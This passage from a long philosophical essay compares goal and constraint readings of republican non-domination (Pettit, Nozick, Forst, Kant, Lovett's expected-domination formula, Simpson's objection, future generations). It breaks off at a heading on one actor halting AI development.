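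This is a good reply in ordinary politics, since a tax inspector or police chief who breaks the rules will rarely prevent more domination than he causes. It is weaker when the official believes that the alternative is a permanent dictatorship over everyone. A maximizer then has to weigh the harm of breaking the law against the harm of the dictatorship, which may be much greater. Pettit's theory gives the official strong reasons to doubt his own judgement and to look for a lawful way to act, but no rule against breaking the law that holds whatever the stakes.

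Some philosophers think this is a reason to stop treating non-domination as a goal to maximize but keep it as an ideal. In *Freedom as non-domination*, McBride (2015) accepts it as a distinctive and attractive ideal but suggests it may fit more easily into an egalitarian theory of justice without Pettit's consequentialism. Robert Nozick, Rainer Forst and philosophers influenced by Kant object more directly to treating people's claims as amounts to add up.

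## Non-domination as a limit on action: the constraint readings

Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against treating people's claims as amounts to add up in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguishes two ways of caring about rights. One is to aim for as few violations as possible, which can mean violating one person's rights to prevent several other violations. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing violations. Nozick was a libertarian and would have objected to much of what republicans want from the state, but his distinction also applies to domination.

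Suppose a moneylender is about to make two sisters his bonded servants for life. You could pay off their debts, but only by enforcing a contract that makes another man your bonded servant, though you would treat him kindly. If you act, one person will be dominated instead of two, so the goal reading seems to favour acting. On the constraint reading, you may not act, because the man has his own claim not to live at your mercy, and the sisters' troubles don't cancel it.

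### Why not just count?

Nozick saw that it looks odd to call domination so bad and yet refuse to bring about less of it. He answers that people are separate. The third man would lose his freedom for the benefit of others, and there is no larger being called society that loses a little in him and gains more in the sisters. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, traces his constraints to each person's capacity to form a plan of life and act on it. That capacity explains why the third man matters, but the sisters have it too, so it doesn't yet explain why two of them don't matter more.

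Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel later offered a better explanation, based on status. If you may dominate one person to spare two, then everyone, including the sisters, has the status of a being whom others may dominate when doing so spares more people. A constraint gives all three a higher standing, even if more of them end up badly treated. Pettit and Braithwaite had similarly argued that a court with unlimited powers lowers the standing of people it never tries. Shelly Kagan replied to the status argument that people might also have a standing as beings worth saving, which a constraint lowers. It isn't obvious which standing matters more, and the status argument probably won't persuade anyone who already disagreed.

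Domination raises a further problem for constraints, because a person can dominate others without doing anything. Anyone can avoid violating Nozick's constraints by staying at home, but a man who inherits slaves is their master before he has decided what to do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a man who rejects patriarchy but may still have unjust power over women because of his position. A constraint against dominating therefore has to require people to give up power or put it under someone else's control, which they may be unable to do alone. This is one reason why the main constraint readings cover institutions as much as individual conduct.

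### Forst: people to whom reasons are owed

In *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination* (2013), Rainer Forst starts from the principle that nobody should be subject to norms that cannot be properly justified to them as a free and equal person. The reasons for a norm must be reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that I may not claim for myself what I deny to you, or assume that you share my values and interests. Generality means that everyone affected must be able to share the reasons. Nobody should have reasonable grounds for rejecting what others propose, though people don't all have to agree.

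Forst (2017) argues in *The Justification of Basic Rights* that domination is fundamentally the denial of a person's standing as an equal authority over the rules they live under. Someone might have every basic liberty securely protected and still be dominated in this sense, if other people decided what those liberties were without giving them a say. Forst grounds this standing in Kant's idea that persons have dignity as makers of law as well as subjects of it. He refuses to derive it from any further value or interest, so there is no underlying good that an official could produce more of by overriding someone.

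You might tell the third man that two is more than one, and that you would accept the same treatment in his place. A sincere maximizer might accept it, so the reciprocity test doesn't clearly rule out deciding by numbers. Forst's stronger objection is that you decided without him. The right to justification makes him an active party who can demand reasons and reject bad ones, and a guardian who reasons correctly on his behalf still hasn't treated him as one.

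This leaves some room for abuse. Forst requires norms to be justifiable both in fact, through procedures in which people take part, and hypothetically, in our best judgment about which reasons would hold up. An actor in a hurry will appeal to the hypothetical kind, since it takes no time and nobody can vote against it. Forst regards basic rights partly as tools for closing the gap between the two kinds, but he gives less help with a case where the procedure will not exist before the danger arrives.

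In *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, Pettit (2024) thinks that he and Forst mostly agree. He accepts that people have a right to justification and suggests that their quarrel over the word "arbitrary" is largely about usage. Forst calls power arbitrary when nobody can justify it to the person under it, and Pettit calls it arbitrary when it puts another's will in charge. Both think such power can't be justified to that person because it puts another's will in charge. Pettit does suspect one real disagreement. He holds that a democracy should choose certain institutions because they will make people free, while Forst may think that the institutions make people free because a democracy chose them.

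Pettit accepts that a clever outsider could in principle know the right institutions before anyone had voted. But he denies that the outsider could free anyone by imposing and maintaining them, because people would then depend on the outsider's continued benevolence.

### Richardson: power over what people owe

In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Henry Richardson holds that people are dominated when someone without proper authority purports to use a normative power over them, meaning a power to change their rights and duties. A feudal lord who announces a new tax claims that his subjects now have a duty to pay it, whereas a robber can make you hand over your wallet without claiming that you have a duty to do so.

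This explains the difference between a tax and a robbery, and between a tax that an elected legislature passes and one that a general decrees. It also makes legitimacy part of the definition of domination. To say whether a power is authorized, Richardson needs an account of fair procedures and of the rights people bring to them, and he takes these from liberalism. So for Richardson, non-domination can't be the single value from which everything else follows, as it is for Pettit.

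The definition can look too narrow. A warlord who claims no authority and shoots people who displease him seems as much a master as the feudal lord. Richardson can condemn him on other grounds, but most republicans would want to call his subjects unfree in the same way as the lord's. The account does better with powers that look mild, such as a right to issue and withdraw licences, because it makes us ask who conferred the right and whether they had the authority to do so.

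### Independence as a right that nobody can trade

Kantian republicans build on the one right that Kant thought people have simply by being human, which is the right not to be constrained by another person's choice, as far as this is compatible with everyone else having the same independence. Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) did much to revive the idea. Pettit cites E. T. Widmer's *Kant's Republic* (2026) as a recent account of it.

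Love (2025), in *The Right to Freedom*, explains why such a right leaves nothing to maximize. If freedom meant being able to do as one likes, a ban on assault would reduce the attacker's freedom to protect the victim's, and the state would have to balance the two. On the Kantian view, I have a right to direct my own will but not yours, so the ban takes away nothing the attacker was entitled to. Everyone can have the whole of this freedom at once, and the state's job is to secure it fully for each person. Governments still make trade-offs, but between interests. When they place street lamps, for example, they weigh safety against light pollution, and people's rights result from that decision rather than being weighed in it.

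Love contrasts this with Pettit, whose state aims to minimize domination and so can't promise anyone a right to be free of a particular form of it. If tolerating some bonded labour lowered total domination, the bonded labourers would have no further complaint on Pettit's view, whereas a Kantian would call their condition unjust regardless of the total. The Kantian right also covers some wrongs that are hard to describe as domination, including murder and assault, so a one-off raid may violate it even if the raiders dominate nobody.

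The claim that rights never conflict means only that my having my rights is compatible with your having yours. A government may still be unable to protect everybody. If a police force can rescue people from only one of two traffickers this week, and one holds ten people and the other holds two, a Kantian will presumably want it to rescue the ten. Numbers can guide the choice of whom to rescue without justifying the enslavement of someone else to rescue them.

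### Is there a quantity to maximize?

Critics have also attacked the goal reading directly. One criticism is that it is unclear what the state is supposed to maximize. If non-domination consists in institutional protection, as Pettit holds, then a state that maximizes it increases protections, and it is far from clear that these can be added into a single amount. A second court of appeal and a stronger trade union each protect somebody, but there is no obvious unit for measuring both.

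Republicans also tend to value non-domination as a condition for other things. *Republicanism and Perfectionism* (Lovett and Whitfield 2013) reports that they generally argue people can't flourish without it. A condition of this kind works more like a threshold to reach than a quantity to maximize. Once people are secure enough to plan their lives and speak their minds, more security may not matter much. Pettit's recent wording also suggests a threshold, since he now asks that everyone have an "adequate" degree of security, equally with others. But while some people remain below the threshold, a government still has to decide whom to help first and whether it may let anyone become less secure, which was the question about the third man.

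Saenz (2008), in *Republicanism: An Unattractive Version of Liberalism*, worries about what a state might do to people for their own good. In the version of Pettit's theory she discusses, interference is not arbitrary if it tracks the relevant interests of the people subjected to it. Colonial rulers in Latin America told the people they conquered, and eventually convinced many of them, that imposed religion served their interest in salvation. Defenders of apartheid said that segregation benefited the segregated. Saenz thinks Pettit cannot rule out such claims, and that the state he proposes could justify banning fizzy drinks and enforcing an hour of daily exercise.

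Pettit would answer that a ruler's own opinion of people's interests is not enough, because people must be able to contest what the ruler does. This answer works fairly well for the ban on fizzy drinks, but less well for people who don't contest their treatment because they have come to believe what their rulers told them. Saenz herself says that the paternalism comes from Pettit's definition of arbitrary power and would remain if he gave up maximizing. She thinks maximizing makes it worse, because it sets no moral limit on the means.

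She also turns Pettit's reasoning against him. He denies that low odds of interference make anyone free, yet he relies on low odds when he says that a maximizing state is unlikely to sacrifice anyone. Saenz argues that people need a guarantee that no greater goal will override their protection. The parallel holds if officials do the calculating in secret. It is weaker if the public controls the calculation, because then no official has unchecked power over the citizens, although this might not reassure an unlucky minority.

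### When Kant allows force

A constraint reading can allow someone to act decisively without permission. Kant held that force is consistent with freedom when it stops someone from wrongfully hindering another's freedom. People who destroy a general's weapons just before his coup take away nothing he had a right to use in that way. Conscripting his neighbours to help, or keeping the whole town under guard afterwards, would be much harder to justify.

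Kant went further in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he argued that people may force each other out of a lawless condition and into a lawful one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People live on a finite surface and can't avoid affecting each other, a starting point that Guyer (2024), in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, builds into his summary of what Kant meant by right.
2. They need to use land and other things. When I claim a field, I put everyone else under a new duty to keep off it. But I am only their equal, and my will alone has no authority to bind them.
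3. Without courts, each person acts on their own view of who owns what. Even if everybody means well, each is exposed to the judgment of all the others.
4. Only a public authority that speaks for everyone can settle these rights without making one party the master of the rest.
5. Someone who won't join such an authority, but stays nearby, keeps their neighbours exposed in this way. The neighbours may therefore compel them to join.

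The third step will be familiar to republicans. Kant objects to lawlessness even when no one is wicked, just as republicans object to slaveholding even when the slaveholder isn't cruel.

On this argument, whoever uses the force must also enter the lawful condition and accept its judgments when they lose. Love's underlying reason is that anyone who can unilaterally structure the rights of others is, to that extent, their master. A founder who forces everyone out of the state of nature and then remains the only judge has merely replaced many unchecked wills with one. A gatekeeper that answered to nobody would fail this test, even if it had ended a lawless race.

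The compulsion must also be limited to people one can't avoid, and Kant did not treat it as a general licence to improve others. He rejected the idea that Europeans might found colonies by force to bring other peoples into a lawful condition, saying that good intentions could not wash away "the stain of injustice" in the means. He anticipated the objection that the whole earth might still be lawless without some initial violence, and replied that this was no better than the excuse of revolutionaries who want to be unjust once so that justice will be safer afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with his permission to use force on one's neighbours. The likeliest explanation is that the colonists could have avoided these peoples by staying at home.

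Kant was even more cautious about states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he accepted that states live in a lawless condition with one another, but he denied that one may force another into a common legal order, since each already has its own legal order. He proposed a voluntary league instead. He feared that a single power that absorbed the others would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

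Modern republicans can't adopt all of this. Kant denied that subjects may resist an established ruler, even one who took power unlawfully. He also divided citizens into active ones, who could vote, and passive ones, who included women and servants, a distinction that *Kant's republican account of citizenship* tries to make sense of without excusing its prejudices. A will hardly seems to represent everyone if most people have no part in forming it. Love and many other recent Kantians therefore require a democratic government whose decisions stay within the limits of basic rights. In practice, they permit force in fewer cases than Kant did, because it must lead to a government that the people it rules can control.

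### Limits that give way

Suppose that no lawful route is open and that keeping the constraint would lead to disaster. Nozick left open whether his constraints hold even when breaking one would prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers who believe in constraints take a threshold view, on which a constraint may not be broken for ordinary gains but may be broken to prevent a great enough harm.

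The constraint readings differ from the goal reading in how much domination an act must prevent to justify the domination it imposes. If an act imposes an amount *c* and prevents an amount *p*, a maximizer approves of it, other things being equal, whenever *p* is greater than *c*. Someone with a threshold forbids it until *p* reaches some level *T*, far above *c*. An absolutist forbids it however large *p* becomes. Only the maximizer would approve of dominating the third man to spare two sisters. Someone with a threshold might also approve of an act that prevented the permanent enslavement of a whole country.

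*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) supports a limit of this kind. It argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely" in his discussion of rights. The separateness of persons may well show that no one should lose their freedom for a modest gain to others, but showing that no gain could ever be enough requires a further argument.

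Thresholds have well-known problems. Nobody has a good account of where *T* lies, and wherever it lies, one more potential victim can turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. Thresholds are also open to abuse, since anyone who wants to break a constraint has a motive to describe the danger as catastrophic. It is also unclear how to account for risk. Saving a million people from certain enslavement may pass the threshold. A five per cent chance of saving twenty million would save the same number on average, but many people who would accept breaking the constraint in the first case would hesitate in the second.

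On a threshold view, a person whose claim is overridden still had that claim, so whoever overrides it owes them an explanation and compensation, and has to restore their freedom as soon as possible. Rousseau's verdict on Cicero, that Rome was right both to honour him and to punish him, fits this view well. The goal reading tends to lose these duties, since a maximizer might recommend compensation, but only if it did some good.

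### The goal side's answer

Defenders of the goal reading think their opponents care more about avoiding wrongdoing themselves than about domination. The moneylender's two servants will live at his mercy for the rest of their lives. If you could have prevented this and didn't, the fact that you dominated nobody yourself is unlikely to console them. Someone who thinks domination is a great evil should want less of it, whoever is responsible, as Pettit's comparison with peace was meant to show.

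The charge isn't quite fair, because a constraint protects the third man as well as the conscience of the person who spares him. It also doesn't license standing by. Love insists that people can be unfree through too little government action as easily as through too much, so a Kantian has strong duties to build institutions that protect the sisters. But if those duties and every permissible use of force aren't enough, the constraint reading does mean accepting a world with more domination in it.

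Pettit also argues that treating non-domination as a goal can accommodate most of what critics of that view want. He treats respect as a demanding good, which requires refraining from certain ways of treating people across a wide range of circumstances, including inconvenient ones. An official who breaks faith with people whenever that would produce better results therefore never respected them. Forst objects that he can hardly imagine a value that could trump a person's right to justification. Pettit asks why it should be a problem if something occasionally could, since a right might also have to give way if that were the only means of saving millions of lives.

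This brings Pettit close to a threshold view, though for different reasons. He requires a better outcome overall, while his opponents require a disaster so large that a claim they regard as binding no longer holds. In ordinary cases, the two views will nearly always lead to the same conclusion.

Lovett and Whitfield go further and argue that the aim of minimizing domination itself generates side constraints. Anyone who wants to reduce all forms of domination must take care not to create new ones, for instance by giving the state so much arbitrary power that it adds more domination than it removes. This is sound advice, and would-be rescuers often ignore it. But the words "more than" make it a rule about comparing amounts of domination. If the new domination were smaller than the old, the rule would allow it, and the third man would go into service.

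## Minimizing expected domination, 2010 to 2026

Frank Lovett, a political theorist at Washington University in St. Louis, gave the reading of non-domination as a goal its most exact form in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). Its central principle, as quoted in a notice of the book by BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, is that a society is just to the extent that its basic structure minimizes "the expected sum total domination" of its present and future members, counting each member's domination equally. The principle is a standard for judging institutions, because the basic structure is a society's main political and social institutions. Using it to justify one actor's seizure of power requires the further premise that private actors may do whatever leads to the institutions with the least domination.

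### The principle as a formula

Lovett holds that people experience domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which somebody else has arbitrary power over them. Cotton, in *Lovett’s Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, explains the parts of this definition. Together with the principle itself, they suggest a formula:

Expected domination = Σ (*p* × *a* × *d* × *n* × *t*)

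The sign Σ means that we work out the product for each possible outcome and add up the results. The letters stand for the following:

- ***a*, arbitrary power.** This is 0 if the powerful party cannot interfere, or if effective rules control everything it does, and 1 if it can do whatever it likes. For Lovett, power is controlled when rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about reliably constrain it. Pettit wants the people under the power to do the controlling, so he would give a higher score to a government that kept strictly to its own rules but answered to nobody.
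- ***d*, dependence.** This is the cost of getting away. An employee who is rich enough to resign tomorrow scores close to 0, however much effort she puts into pleasing her boss. A slave whom the law will hunt down scores 1.
- ***n*, the number of people under the power.** Nobody's domination counts for more than anyone else's.
- ***t*, the time it lasts,** in years.
- ***p*, the probability** that this outcome will come about.

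Lovett states his principle in words, and multiplication is only one way to combine its parts. Multiplication is consistent with his definition, under which there is no domination if either arbitrary power or dependence is missing. The result is measured in person-years of complete domination.

Suppose 300 islanders need a boat to reach their jobs and the hospital on the mainland. Several small boats make the crossing now. A shipping firm has offered to buy them all, and the council thinks the owners are 40 per cent likely to sell. If they do, the firm will have a monopoly for ten years and can refuse any passenger it likes. The council could prevent this by granting a ten-year monopoly to Mrs Hale, a retired captain whom everybody trusts. She would have the same power as the firm. Alternatively, the council could grant her the monopoly but set up an appeals board that can overrule her.

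| Choice | *p* | *a* | *d* | *n* | *t* | Expected domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the boats alone | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 300 | 10 | 480 |
| Monopoly for Mrs Hale, no controls | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 300 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Monopoly for Mrs Hale, with an appeals board | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 300 | 10 | 150 |

The scores are invented, and nobody could measure arbitrary power to one decimal place. But whatever the exact scores, a preventive monopoly can't reduce expected domination if it is as arbitrary, as hard to escape, as large and as long-lasting as the one it prevents, because it is certain and the other is only possible. To reduce expected domination, it must score lower in at least one of these respects, by enough to offset the difference in probability. The appeals board achieves this by cutting *a* from 0.8 to 0.1.

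The table does not account for Mrs Hale's kindness. Suppose the council thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that she would ever abuse her position and a 50 per cent chance that the firm would, and also multiplies the scores by those probabilities. Her unchecked monopoly then scores 24 and leaving the boats alone scores 240, so the ranking reverses. The main dispute about probability is whether the council may do this.

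### What the formula leaves open

There are usually two ways to reduce domination, and the formula doesn't favour either. For employees whose boss can treat them as he pleases, Lovett's remedy is an unconditional basic income for everyone, which would lower *d* because the employees could afford to leave. Cotton points out that the state could instead ban employment contracts that give bosses this kind of power, which would lower *a*. These policies would have very different effects on who works, who pays and who gets rich, but a minimizer might have no reason to prefer either. Cotton concludes that we need other values, especially equality, to choose between them. That seems right, though it shows only that the principle is incomplete.

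Cotton's objection to Lovett's account of a social relationship is more damaging. For Lovett, two parties have a social relationship only if the best course for one depends on what the other does or is likely to do. A commuter buying a newspaper at a busy station has no such relationship with the seller, because flattery won't lower the price and rudeness won't raise it. Cotton imagines a factory that dumps waste on a poor farmer's land. The farmer has no money to offer, and the factory's guards and lawyers make threats useless. Since nothing he does could change the factory's best course, Cotton argues that on Lovett's account the two have no social relationship, and so the factory does not dominate him.

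This would be a strange result, because only the farmer's complete powerlessness puts him outside the definition. Lovett could avoid it by saying that one-way dependence is enough. The farmer has to plan his planting around the factory even if nothing the factory does depends on him. A republican who worries about very great differences in power should probably accept one-way dependence as enough, since otherwise a power too great for anyone to influence would not count as domination.

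### Does a master's kindness count?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think republicans have not found a separate kind of freedom. They defend pure negative freedom, on which only physical prevention makes a person unfree. *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability* (Jafarov and Huseynli, 2022) explains that Carter and Kramer can still account for power that nobody has used yet, because they weigh possible interference by its probability. They also count which actions a person can perform together. An islander may be able to cross to the mainland or to insult Mrs Hale, but perhaps not both. If so, he is less free than someone with his own boat, even if she never refuses him.

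Carter concludes that the two ideas of freedom are different but lead to the same judgements about how free people are and how to make them freer. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, defends this conclusion against Pettit's theory, arguing that the protection Pettit demands for everyone also promotes pure negative freedom. Moen thinks republicans could still make their ideal distinctive if they stopped treating some kinds of interference as a loss of freedom and demanded stronger protection against the rest. But citizens would then have to be very committed to providing that protection, and a state that tried to instil this commitment would shape their preferences more than a society with many ways of life should accept. Robert Goodin and others renew Paley's objection that non-domination is an obscure name for secure non-interference.

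In 2022, Lovett and Sean Ingham repeated Pettit's answer that a kinder master is still a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them for two things that would change this: curbing his arbitrary power and reducing his subjects' dependence on him. The formula represents his arbitrary power as *a* and their dependence as *d*, and neither changes when he becomes kinder.

Moen's claim is plausible for ordinary law-making. To reduce interference, a state usually has to check somebody's power, which also reduces domination. The views lead to different recommendations when no check is available and the choice is between a trustworthy person with unlimited power and a gamble on something worse. The islanders would face this choice if they couldn't set up an appeals board. Carter and Kramer would then have good reason to recommend Mrs Hale, but Lovett would not.

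*Domination and Freedom* offers a possible compromise by arguing that a kind master changes the quality of his slaves' freedom but not its amount. This fits what most people would say about Mrs Hale, that she would be a much better monopolist to live under than the firm but wouldn't make anybody more independent. The council would still need a way to weigh quality against amount.

### Three probabilities

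Republicans don't ignore probability. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, write that social structures should maximize the non-domination a person can expect. They object only to one way of using probability, and the island example shows which. The council might ask three things:

1. **How likely is it that someone will gain unchecked power over the islanders?** This counts. It is the 40 per cent chance that the boat owners sell, and it belongs in *p*.
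2. **If the ferry's owner wanted to refuse a passenger, how likely is it that the refusal would stand?** This also counts. An appeals board that overturns nine refusals in ten makes the owner's power less arbitrary, so it lowers *a*.
3. **How likely is it that the owner will want to refuse anyone?** This does not count. To use it would be to give the owner credit for her character.

In Lovett and Pettit's terms, protection should make non-interference as probable as possible, no matter what the powerful party wants or how likely it is to want it. A calculation of expected domination can therefore include uncertainty about whether a dominator will exist and how well the controls will work, but not uncertainty about what an existing dominator will choose.

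This fits Pettit's distinction between domination and the mere risk of it. He grants that people already under someone's power have reason to worry more when interference is more likely, but their complaint about the power itself doesn't shrink as interference becomes less likely.

A republican may therefore prefer Mrs Hale to a cruel owner, but only for reasons separate from non-domination. Many republicans think non-interference has some value of its own, though they disagree about how much. If the islanders care enough about getting to the hospital, they might reasonably accept her unchecked monopoly while admitting that it makes them less free.

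The line between the two uncertainties is sometimes hard to draw. Suppose the firm has the money and the boat owners are eager to sell, so the firm could have its monopoly tomorrow if it chose. By Pettit's definition it does not dominate the islanders yet, since it still lacks the boats. But they already depend on its will and have reason to defer to its directors. It seems better to set *p* at 1 in such a case, because otherwise an agent could avoid being counted in the sum by staying one easy step away from power.

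### Could everyone gang up on anyone?

If possible interference is enough for domination, then perhaps everybody dominates everybody. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit's theory leads to roughly this conclusion.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. In one version, one master is ready to attack and the other two refuse to join him. The slave is clearly at the mercy of those two, because either could change his mind. In another version, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree. Two masters would now have to change their minds instead of one, but flattering them is still a sensible precaution, and republicans take the need to flatter as a sign of domination.

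Simpson gives an example set in rural India, where villagers have lynched Dalits, whom the caste system treats as untouchable, for drawing water from a well that the upper castes also use. He imagines a strong young Dalit who could fight off one attacker but not two, and supposes that the villagers all come to reject caste. The young man can now draw water without worry, but only the villagers' own convictions stop them from attacking him. Simpson argues that if a master's good convictions don't make a slave free, as Pettit says, then the villagers' good convictions can't make the Dalit free either.

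In Pettit's theory, the people stop the government from dominating them by voting, protesting and, if necessary, rebelling. Simpson objects that a people strong enough to resist the state is also strong enough to crush any one person. Each citizen is therefore at the mercy of either the state or the people, so nobody can have republican freedom. He concludes that freedom has to rest partly on the virtue of one's fellow citizens, as older republicans thought.

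Lovett and Pettit answer that a collection of people who could combine does not yet have the power to do anything. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and Lovett and Pettit suppose that two of them would like to. These two still can't attack her together unless each knows that the other wants to and they share some idea of where and when to do it. Finding out is risky in a healthy society, because anyone who suggests an attack to the wrong neighbour will be in trouble. Until the two discover each other, there is only a risk that a gang will form.

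If a Black customer walked into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, the white customers all knew that any one of them could order him out and the rest would help, without any meeting or plan. Lovett and Pettit say that such a group dominates the customer even if everyone leaves him alone that day.

They use the same distinction to explain how the people can control the state. In a good democracy, everybody knows that protests against an unconstitutional government will find support, and organisations are ready to lead them. Nobody expects similar support for an attack on a random citizen. The habits that make people ready to resist the government would probably turn them against the attacker.

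Pettit's 2026 paper adds a comparison with traffic. Drivers control the roads together by following rules that avoid collisions, but this doesn't give them the power to attack cyclists together, because they have no shared plan for doing so. Pettit is answering a new form of Simpson's objection from Niko Kolodny, who thinks the main evil is ranking below another person rather than being in their power. Kolodny argues that the people wouldn't need to attack anyone themselves, since they could stop restraining the state and let it attack them. Pettit replies that a plan to check the government does not give people a plan to stop checking it.

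This reply is convincing for a random individual but less so for an unpopular minority. If most voters dislike some group and know that they do, an election gives them a ready-made way to act on that dislike. Pettit would use constitutional limits and independent courts to prevent this. The minority's freedom would then depend on how hard it is for a determined majority to overcome those protections.

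Lovett and Pettit's answer also makes freedom depend on what people know about each other. The young man at the well is free if the villagers have no common understanding that they would back an attack. Their expectations matter more than their convictions, so Pettit can say that he isn't relying on their virtue. In practice expectations and convictions go together, because people expect support for a lynching mostly in places where many would support one. Simpson seems right that a free society needs decent citizens, but he hasn't shown that this puts each of us at everyone else's mercy.

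In the formula, *p* should therefore include gangs that might form, weighted by how likely they are to form. This weighting doesn't apply to a single powerful agent, which doesn't need to coordinate with anyone and so dominates as soon as it has the means and knows it.

### When is a possible villain ignorable?

Ingham and Lovett gave another answer to Simpson in 2019, which Jafarov and Huseynli describe and then attack. Ingham and Lovett call the preferences a person might have his "type". Your flatmate could conceivably be the type who would lock you in and accept a long prison sentence for it. They say we may ignore this type if it would make no practical difference for everyone to learn that he isn't like that, and it would make none because everyone already assumes he isn't. A slave's master, by contrast, could have him beaten just by speaking to the foreman. If everyone learned for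 certain that the master would never do it, the slave could stop flattering him. We therefore can't ignore the cruel type, and the master dominates the slave.

Ingham and Lovett describe a gentle husband in a society whose law lets husbands forbid their wives to work. His wife is certain he never would, but employers don't know this and won't hire a married woman whose husband might make her leave. Ingham and Lovett conclude that he dominates her even though the probability that he will interfere is zero, so domination cannot simply be the probability of interference.

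Jafarov and Huseynli reply that the example shifts from the husband to the employers halfway through. The probability that the husband will stop her working is zero, but the probability that the employers will is high. If the employers are part of what makes her unfree, the calculation should include them from the start, and her unfreedom is then a matter of probability after all. This is a good objection to the example, but less clearly one to the republican view, because the employers behave as they do only because the law gives husbands this power, and the obvious remedy is to change the law.

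They also offer a counterexample to the definition. A woman is terminally ill and deeply depressed, and neither she nor anyone else cares whether she leaves the house. Her husband has the legal power to stop her from leaving. Learning that he would never use it would change nobody's behaviour, so on Ingham and Lovett's test the type of husband who would use it is ignorable, even though her husband still has the power. The case is unusual, but it shows that domination can be present when nobody is adjusting their behaviour to it. Lovett and Pettit's question, whether an agent is actually able to interfere if it wants to, seems a better test.

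### Equal and adequate security

Since *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit has usually described the goal as a standard everyone should reach. The state should give each citizen equal and adequate security in the basic liberties. The test of adequacy is still whether people can look each other in the eye, and Lovett and Pettit add that people should be able to do so "by the most demanding local criteria".

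Suppose a government must choose between two sets of laws for a hundred people. Under the first, officials have some petty power over everyone, which scores 0.1 per person and 10 in total. Under the second, ninety-five people are fully secure and five are wholly at the mercy of their employers, which scores 1 for each of the five and 5 in total. A minimizer would choose the second. Pettit would choose the first, provided people could still look officials in the eye. He quotes Cicero's remark that liberty which "isn't equal throughout" is not liberty at all.

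In 1997 Pettit hoped that maximizing non-domination would by itself lead to equality. The goal of equal and adequate security includes equality, so the five employees no longer depend on that hope.

Under this standard, a state can also stop short of complete protection. People can live with the threat of trivial penalties, and social norms or concern for reputation may restrain a rich neighbour well enough without a law. A state minimizing total domination has a reason to continue until no avoidable domination remains. Braithwaite and Pettit had wanted a target that officials could at some point meet, and adequate protection for everyone is a better target of that kind than the smallest possible total.

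This approach gives little help when nobody can reach its standard. If every available option leaves some people at another's mercy, a government needs to know whether it is better to leave a few people under a harsh power or many under a mild one, and for how long. It will then probably have to compare amounts, much as Lovett does. The two approaches are therefore less opposed than they look, since one describes what a free society would be like and the other ranks societies that fall short of it.

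Pettit and Lovett have continued to argue about a related point. In *Freedom in the well-ordered republic* (2025), Pettit complained that Lovett thinks too much about whether choices are free and too little about whether citizens count equally as free persons. Lovett replied in *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) that the language of free choice is better for most purposes apart from rhetoric. The difference matters because we can count choices and add up how exposed each one is, but it makes much less sense to add up whether people have the status of free citizens.

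Lovett may also have come to give non-domination less priority. In an exchange published alongside *Response to Eric MacGilvray’s Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, Eric MacGilvray reads Lovett's 2022 book as retreating, cautiously and somewhat ambiguously, from the view that non-domination always comes before other political values. If other values can outweigh it, the option with the smallest expected domination may not be the right choice.

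### People who do not exist yet

Lovett's principle includes a society's future members, so if a law will expose people to domination in a century, that counts against the law today. Patrick Taylor Smith went further in 2013 and argued that the present generation dominates later ones through climate change, because we can alter the conditions they will live in more or less as we please, and they cannot resist or hold us to account.

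The standard definitions don't easily cover this. People born in 2300 can't do anything that affects us, so on Cotton's reading of Lovett we have no social relationship with them, just as the factory has none with the farmer. Katz (2017), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, distinguishes an "outcome" conception of domination from a "relational" one and finds that either can coherently cover people whose lives never overlap with ours, but only if republicans depart from Pettit and Lovett on how to define domination and what is wrong with it.

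Even if we dominate future people, they can't vote, and anyone who speaks for them has to guess what they would want. *What’s wrong with the presentist bias* argues that democracies should therefore represent them only on issues that threaten to lead to their domination. This limit is sensible, because someone who could speak for future people on every question would have a great deal of power over the living, and nobody could contradict them.

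Present decisions can also affect who will dominate whom among future contemporaries. If we set up a hereditary monarchy, its subjects in 2200 will live under whoever is king then. A research summary from the Society for Applied Philosophy (2026) argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on equality between generations, and that we have duties to promote a future in which contemporaries relate to each other as equals. Lovett's principle covers this kind of domination without any change to his definition, because the master and the subjects are alive at the same time.

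It can also outweigh everything else in the sum. Suppose a government is sure to dominate one million people completely for twenty years, a total of 20 million person-years. The only alternative carries a 1 per cent chance of a dynasty that lasts a thousand years and completely dominates ten million people at any one time. That is an expected 100 million person-years, so a minimizer should accept the government. But if the chance of the dynasty is 0.1 per cent, the figure falls to 10 million, and the minimizer should take the risk. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart in practice, or predict how long a dynasty will last, so a ruler who wanted to stay in power could easily choose figures that justified it.

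A principle that only minimizes domination also faces a problem about future people. The smaller a society's future population, the fewer people there will be to dominate, and a society with no future members would have no future domination. Lovett could reply that people value things besides freedom from domination, or that we should compare institutions for a given population. Maximizing non-domination avoids the conclusion that fewer people are better, but it may imply that a society should have as many free citizens as possible. The two goals are equivalent when the population is fixed, but a republican has to say which one they mean when a decision affects how many people there will be.

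## One actor halting AI development: the proposal and its critics

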